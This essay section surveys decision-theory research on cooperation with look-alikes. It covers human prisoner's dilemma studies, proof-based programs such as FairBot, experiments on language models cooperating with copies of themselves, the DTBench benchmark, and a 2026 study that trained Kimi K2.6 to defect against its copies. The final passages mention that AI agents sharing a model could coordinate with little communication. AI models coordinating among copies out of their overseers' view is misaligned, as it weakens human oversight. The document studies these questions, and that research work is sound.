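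Selfish players who followed causal decision theory would have defected in all four games. But the results don't show that the cooperators were thinking about similarity. A larger reward for mutual cooperation also gives a kind person more reason to cooperate, and participants expected more cooperation from others in the games where mutual cooperation paid more. Even at a 60% cooperation rate, both players would cooperate in only 36% of randomly matched pairs.

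An experiment in *Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) bears more directly on the dispute between the decision theories. Students played one-shot dilemmas and sometimes learned the other player's move before making their own.

| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's move | 37% |

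The other player must have either cooperated or defected. If students who did not know which had imagined each possibility and chosen as they would have in that case, between 3% and 16% would have cooperated, whatever they expected the other player to do. The actual share was more than twice the upper limit.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) could explain this. Before a student knows the other player's move, her own choice may be evidence about it, but once she knows the move, her choice gives her no further evidence. Shafir and Tversky instead thought that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility. The percentages fit both explanations, and the second does not attribute the result to better reasoning.

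Shafir and Tversky also gave people a version of Newcomb's problem in which a computer program supposedly predicted their choice. About 65% took only the box whose contents depended on the prediction. Professional philosophers leaned the other way in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, where about 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and about 31% towards taking one. In a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 users of LessWrong, an internet forum where many people reject causal decision theory, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about nine to one.

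These surveys record opinions about an imaginary case, and opinions vary greatly between communities. Cooperation also does not seem to be a sign of greater insight, since people with higher general intelligence tend to cooperate less in one-shot dilemmas. Some pairs of people earn more than two CDT agents would, but there is little evidence that they do so by recognising that they think alike.

### Programs that compare their code

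Programs can cooperate with their copies every time. In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program for a prisoner's dilemma in which both players can read the other's source code:

```
program CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to mine:  cooperate
    otherwise:                                defect
```

The program can obtain its own code by a standard construction and compare it with its opponent's. Two CliqueBots always cooperate, and no opponent can defect against a cooperating CliqueBot, because a CliqueBot cooperates only with programs that run the same code.

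Suppose one player submits CliqueBot in a game with the twin dilemma's payoffs. If the other also submits CliqueBot, each gets $1,000,000. If the other submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and the other player gets at most $1,000. Neither player can gain by switching from CliqueBot alone, so a pair of CliqueBots is a Nash equilibrium, as Moshe Tennenholtz later pointed out.

Unlike in the twin dilemma, each player's code here affects what the other does, because the other reads it. A causalist can therefore recommend submitting CliqueBot. The program shows that a machine can cooperate reliably with a copy of itself, but it doesn't settle what agents should do when they can't inspect each other.

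CliqueBot defects against every program that differs from it at all, even one that behaves identically. An obvious improvement is to simulate the opponent to see whether it cooperates, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced simulation with proof. The paper's program, FairBot, cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when its opponent will too.

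When FairBot plays itself, each copy looks for a proof that the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with FairBot's definition. Vladimir Slepnev proved that the copies cooperate. His proof uses Löb's theorem, by which Peano Arithmetic proves φ whenever it proves "if φ is provable, then φ".

Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B mean "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

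1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, and the first cooperates if it finds a proof of B. Peano Arithmetic can verify this from their code, so it proves

$$\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner A \urcorner) \rightarrow B \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner B \urcorner) \rightarrow A.$$

2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 1, both programs would then cooperate. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves

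$$\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner A \land B \urcorner) \rightarrow (A \land B).$$

3. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds this proof, or another proof that its opponent cooperates, and cooperates.

The theorem that stopped a parent agent from trusting its successor here leads two programs to cooperate, but this result depends on which proof the programs search for. Another program might defect only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the four steps shows that two copies of this program both defect.

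FairBot as described may have to search through infinitely many proofs. A practical version checks only proofs up to some length, and Barasz and colleagues explain that it still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with a version of itself written in another programming language. The two versions can even use different axioms. One can add to Peano Arithmetic the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, while the other adds the true axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

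FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn it more. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table gives each program's own move.

| Program | Against its copy | Against FairBot | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
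|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot's second test needs an extra axiom, that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because Peano Arithmetic doesn't prove that this program cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires the axiom, which Peano Arithmetic cannot prove. PrudentBot's designers supply it as an assumption, as people do when they assert a Gödel sentence.

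PrudentBot is not the best possible program against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues tried to define the best program of this kind in a useful way, but found several obstacles to some of the natural definitions.

### Telling a language model that it faces itself

Developers can run two copies of a language model with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same prompt. The copies may still answer differently, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Researchers can lie to a model about whom it is playing, which helps them separate the effect of believing it is playing a copy from the effect of actually playing one.

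In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used such a lie in a game of twenty rounds. In each round, two models each received 10 points and could contribute any number of them to a common pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the models shared it equally. Each point contributed therefore returned only 0.8 points to the model that gave it. If both contributed everything, each finished the round with 16 points, compared with 10 if neither contributed.

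The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. Telling the models they were playing themselves lowered their average contributions by between 0.4 and 2.8 points when both had instructions to favour collective welfare, and raised them by between 2.0 and 3.3 points when both had instructions to favour their own payoff.

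A second study reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules each round, and no longer asked the models to explain themselves before contributing. The average effect never exceeded 1.3 points in either direction. Long and Teplica had noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes seemed suspicious or annoyed when the first study kept reminding it that it was playing Claude Sonnet 4. The first results may therefore reflect the reminders as well as the models' views about copies.

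### From 0% to 100% similar

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which nine models were given a single prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the players were supposed to be. Each model made ten decisions at each score. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

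Six models moved from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. The other three behaved differently:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its decisions at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.
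- GPT-4o mixed the two moves at every score and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

The six models' written reasoning suggests that kindness alone does not explain their choices. A second model sorted the reasons they gave. Their own payoff was an important consideration throughout, and they rarely appealed to everyone's welfare. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. A model's stated reasons don't always explain its choice, but they are more direct evidence of reasoning about similarity than the human experiments provide.

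A score such as "60% similar" does not by itself tell a player what to do. Most often, the models took it as the probability that the other player would make the same move, and assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating is then worth 3s dollars, where s is the score, and defecting is worth $1. Cooperating is better if s is above one third. In a few examples, models assumed instead that a player who didn't match them would do the opposite. Defecting against a cooperator then becomes possible, and the comparison is

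$$3s > s + 5(1-s),$$

which requires s to be above 5/7, or about 71%. At a score of 60%, the two interpretations recommend different moves.

Kundu and colleagues also defined an equilibrium for players who are partly alike. A player who considers switching strategies assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b and will otherwise stay put. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0. If b is 1, the players are exact copies and in equilibrium use whichever shared strategy is best for all of them, so two copies cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma like Hofstadter's. The theory doesn't prove that this is the rational way to choose, because it assumes the connection between the players' choices that a causalist would ignore.

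Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when the prompt said that a similarity score was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Models that judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning consistently rated that model as very similar to themselves. An opponent could exploit a model that cooperates on such weak evidence, whereas FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

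Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which language models' cooperation depended on whether they expected the other player to reach the same conclusion, not on whether the other player was the same model.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found that models cooperated more when their internal representations were similar. But one of its games was to guess a secret word from a one-word hint. Similar models may do well at that game because they understand each other's hints, without either model giving anything up.

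### What models think of the theories

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a benchmark in 2024, now called DTBench, that tests models on Newcomb-like problems. Some questions ask what a given decision theory would recommend, and others ask what the model itself would do or which theory it agrees with. Epoch AI reports scores on the 407 questions about what a theory would recommend. Guessing would score 40%, and a perfect model should get close to 100%. The other questions have no agreed answers, so they don't count towards the score.

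More capable models tend to prefer the answers that EDT gives. The correlation between capability and this preference is about 0.8 across all the models tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Anthropic found the same trend in its own evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.

This doesn't mean that the models accept EDT. EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) give the same answer to almost all of the benchmark's questions, as members of its team explained in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7. The team included few problems like the smoking case, and did not assume that EDT would advise against smoking in them. The review also reports that the model said no when asked directly whether it endorsed EDT.

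Nobody knows why the trend exists. Stronger models may reason better about these problems, or they may have learned more from writers who favour one-boxing. The wording of a question also matters. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found in an informal test that all the major models took one box in Newcomb's problem. In another informal test, Claude Fable took two boxes until the prompt included an instruction to ignore what most philosophers think.

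### Training Kimi against its copies

In August 2026, researchers showed that training can push a model the other way. They used Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was one of the six models that cooperated with very similar players. They wrote 32 short scenarios, each a prisoner's dilemma between Kimi and another instance with the same weights and the same prompt. In one, two market vendors could hold their prices or slash them. In another, each copy wrote a haiku, and mentioning a river counted as cooperating. The payoffs in the basic version were as follows, with Kimi's points first:

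| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Kimi defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating meant giving up one point so that the copy got two. In some scenarios, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

Kimi made sixteen attempts at each scenario. The researchers scored each attempt by the average points its move would earn against the other fifteen. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

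Suppose twelve of the sixteen attempts cooperate and four defect. A cooperator meets eleven other cooperators and four defectors, so it averages (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47 points. A defector meets twelve cooperators and three other defectors, so it averages 24/15, or 1.6 points. The group's average is 0.75 points. Training therefore makes defection more likely and cooperation less likely, although the group would average 1 point if all sixteen attempts cooperated.

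In the basic game, a defector in a group of sixteen scores 17/15 of a point more than a cooperator, whatever the mixture of moves, because both are graded against nearly the same set of opponents. CDT makes the same comparison when it holds the twin's act fixed. As defection spreads, the group's average score falls towards zero, but the defectors still outscore the remaining cooperators. If all sixteen attempts make the same move, they all score the same, and training has nothing to reinforce.

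Published examples of Kimi's reasoning illustrate the change. At the first training step, Kimi wavered, then concluded that its copy would do whatever Kimi did, and held its price. At step 70, the last, it again noted that the other vendor was the same model, but concluded that both would follow the dominant strategy, so it cut its price sharply.

The training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory in general. In 1,000 answers to an open question about which theory is correct, it became 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT. On DTBench's 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers, about a third of those that had agreed only with EDT, changed to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way.

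Only three of those 24 questions were about a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Seven involved a predictor, and others were about groups or purely abstract, so the change extended beyond the game Kimi had played. Kimi still got nearly 90% of the benchmark's capability questions right, so the change was not simply due to lost knowledge of what the theories recommend.

Kimi's new opinion was not very stable, though. When the researchers asked it twenty times whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, it never answered yes before training and answered yes 18 times afterwards. But when they asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it answered no all twenty times, both before and after training. In those answers, it seems to have reasoned its way to the forum's usual view.

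### Whether Kimi should have cooperated

Kimi's copies could give different answers by chance, so they were not twins in the strictest sense. Suppose the copy cooperates with probability c if Kimi cooperates and with probability d if Kimi defects. Under EDT, cooperating in the basic game is worth 2c − 1 and defecting is worth 2d, so Kimi should cooperate if c − d is above one half.

If Kimi knows that it always makes the same choice in this situation, but not which, c is 1 and d is 0, so it should cooperate. If it already knows that it cooperates exactly 90% of the time, it learns nothing new about the copy from its own choice. Both c and d are 0.9, so it should defect. If it considers every possible rate of cooperation equally likely, c is 2/3 and d is 1/3, and under EDT it should again defect. An agent following EDT therefore needs to know how its random choices work, not just that it faces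 a copy.

Kimi could instead pick one probability of cooperating, p, for itself and its copy. In the basic game, each then averages p points, so it is best always to cooperate. In the games with a reward of 10 for defecting alone, each averages 9p − 8p² points, so it is best to cooperate 9/16 of the time. This earns about 2.5 points on average, compared with 1 for always cooperating. Some defection in those games was therefore reasonable for copies that could randomise, but always defecting earns nothing in either kind of game.

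The researchers suggest training a model to choose the policy it would want every copy to follow, and then to follow it. In the basic game, such a model would always cooperate, so there would be no defection for training to reinforce. In games where the best policy chooses between actions at random, the model would also need a reliable source of randomness, such as a random number tool.

The researchers describe their result as an initial demonstration in a very simplified setting, designed to produce the effect with few resources. Developers are unlikely to train commercial models on games so close to the twin dilemma, and the pressure towards CDT may be weaker and noisier in more ordinary tasks with several agents. The researchers have no good estimate of the effect's size in those tasks, and think that other training might easily override it. The concern is still reasonable, because *Embedded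 Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests that agents built on shared models could use their similarity to coordinate with very little communication, and training of this kind could teach them not to.

The researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same open question, and each chose FDT in all 100 answers. Choosing FDT in a survey is easier than acting on it in a game, and models from the same company can differ. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, defected every time, even against a player it believed to be 100% similar to itself.
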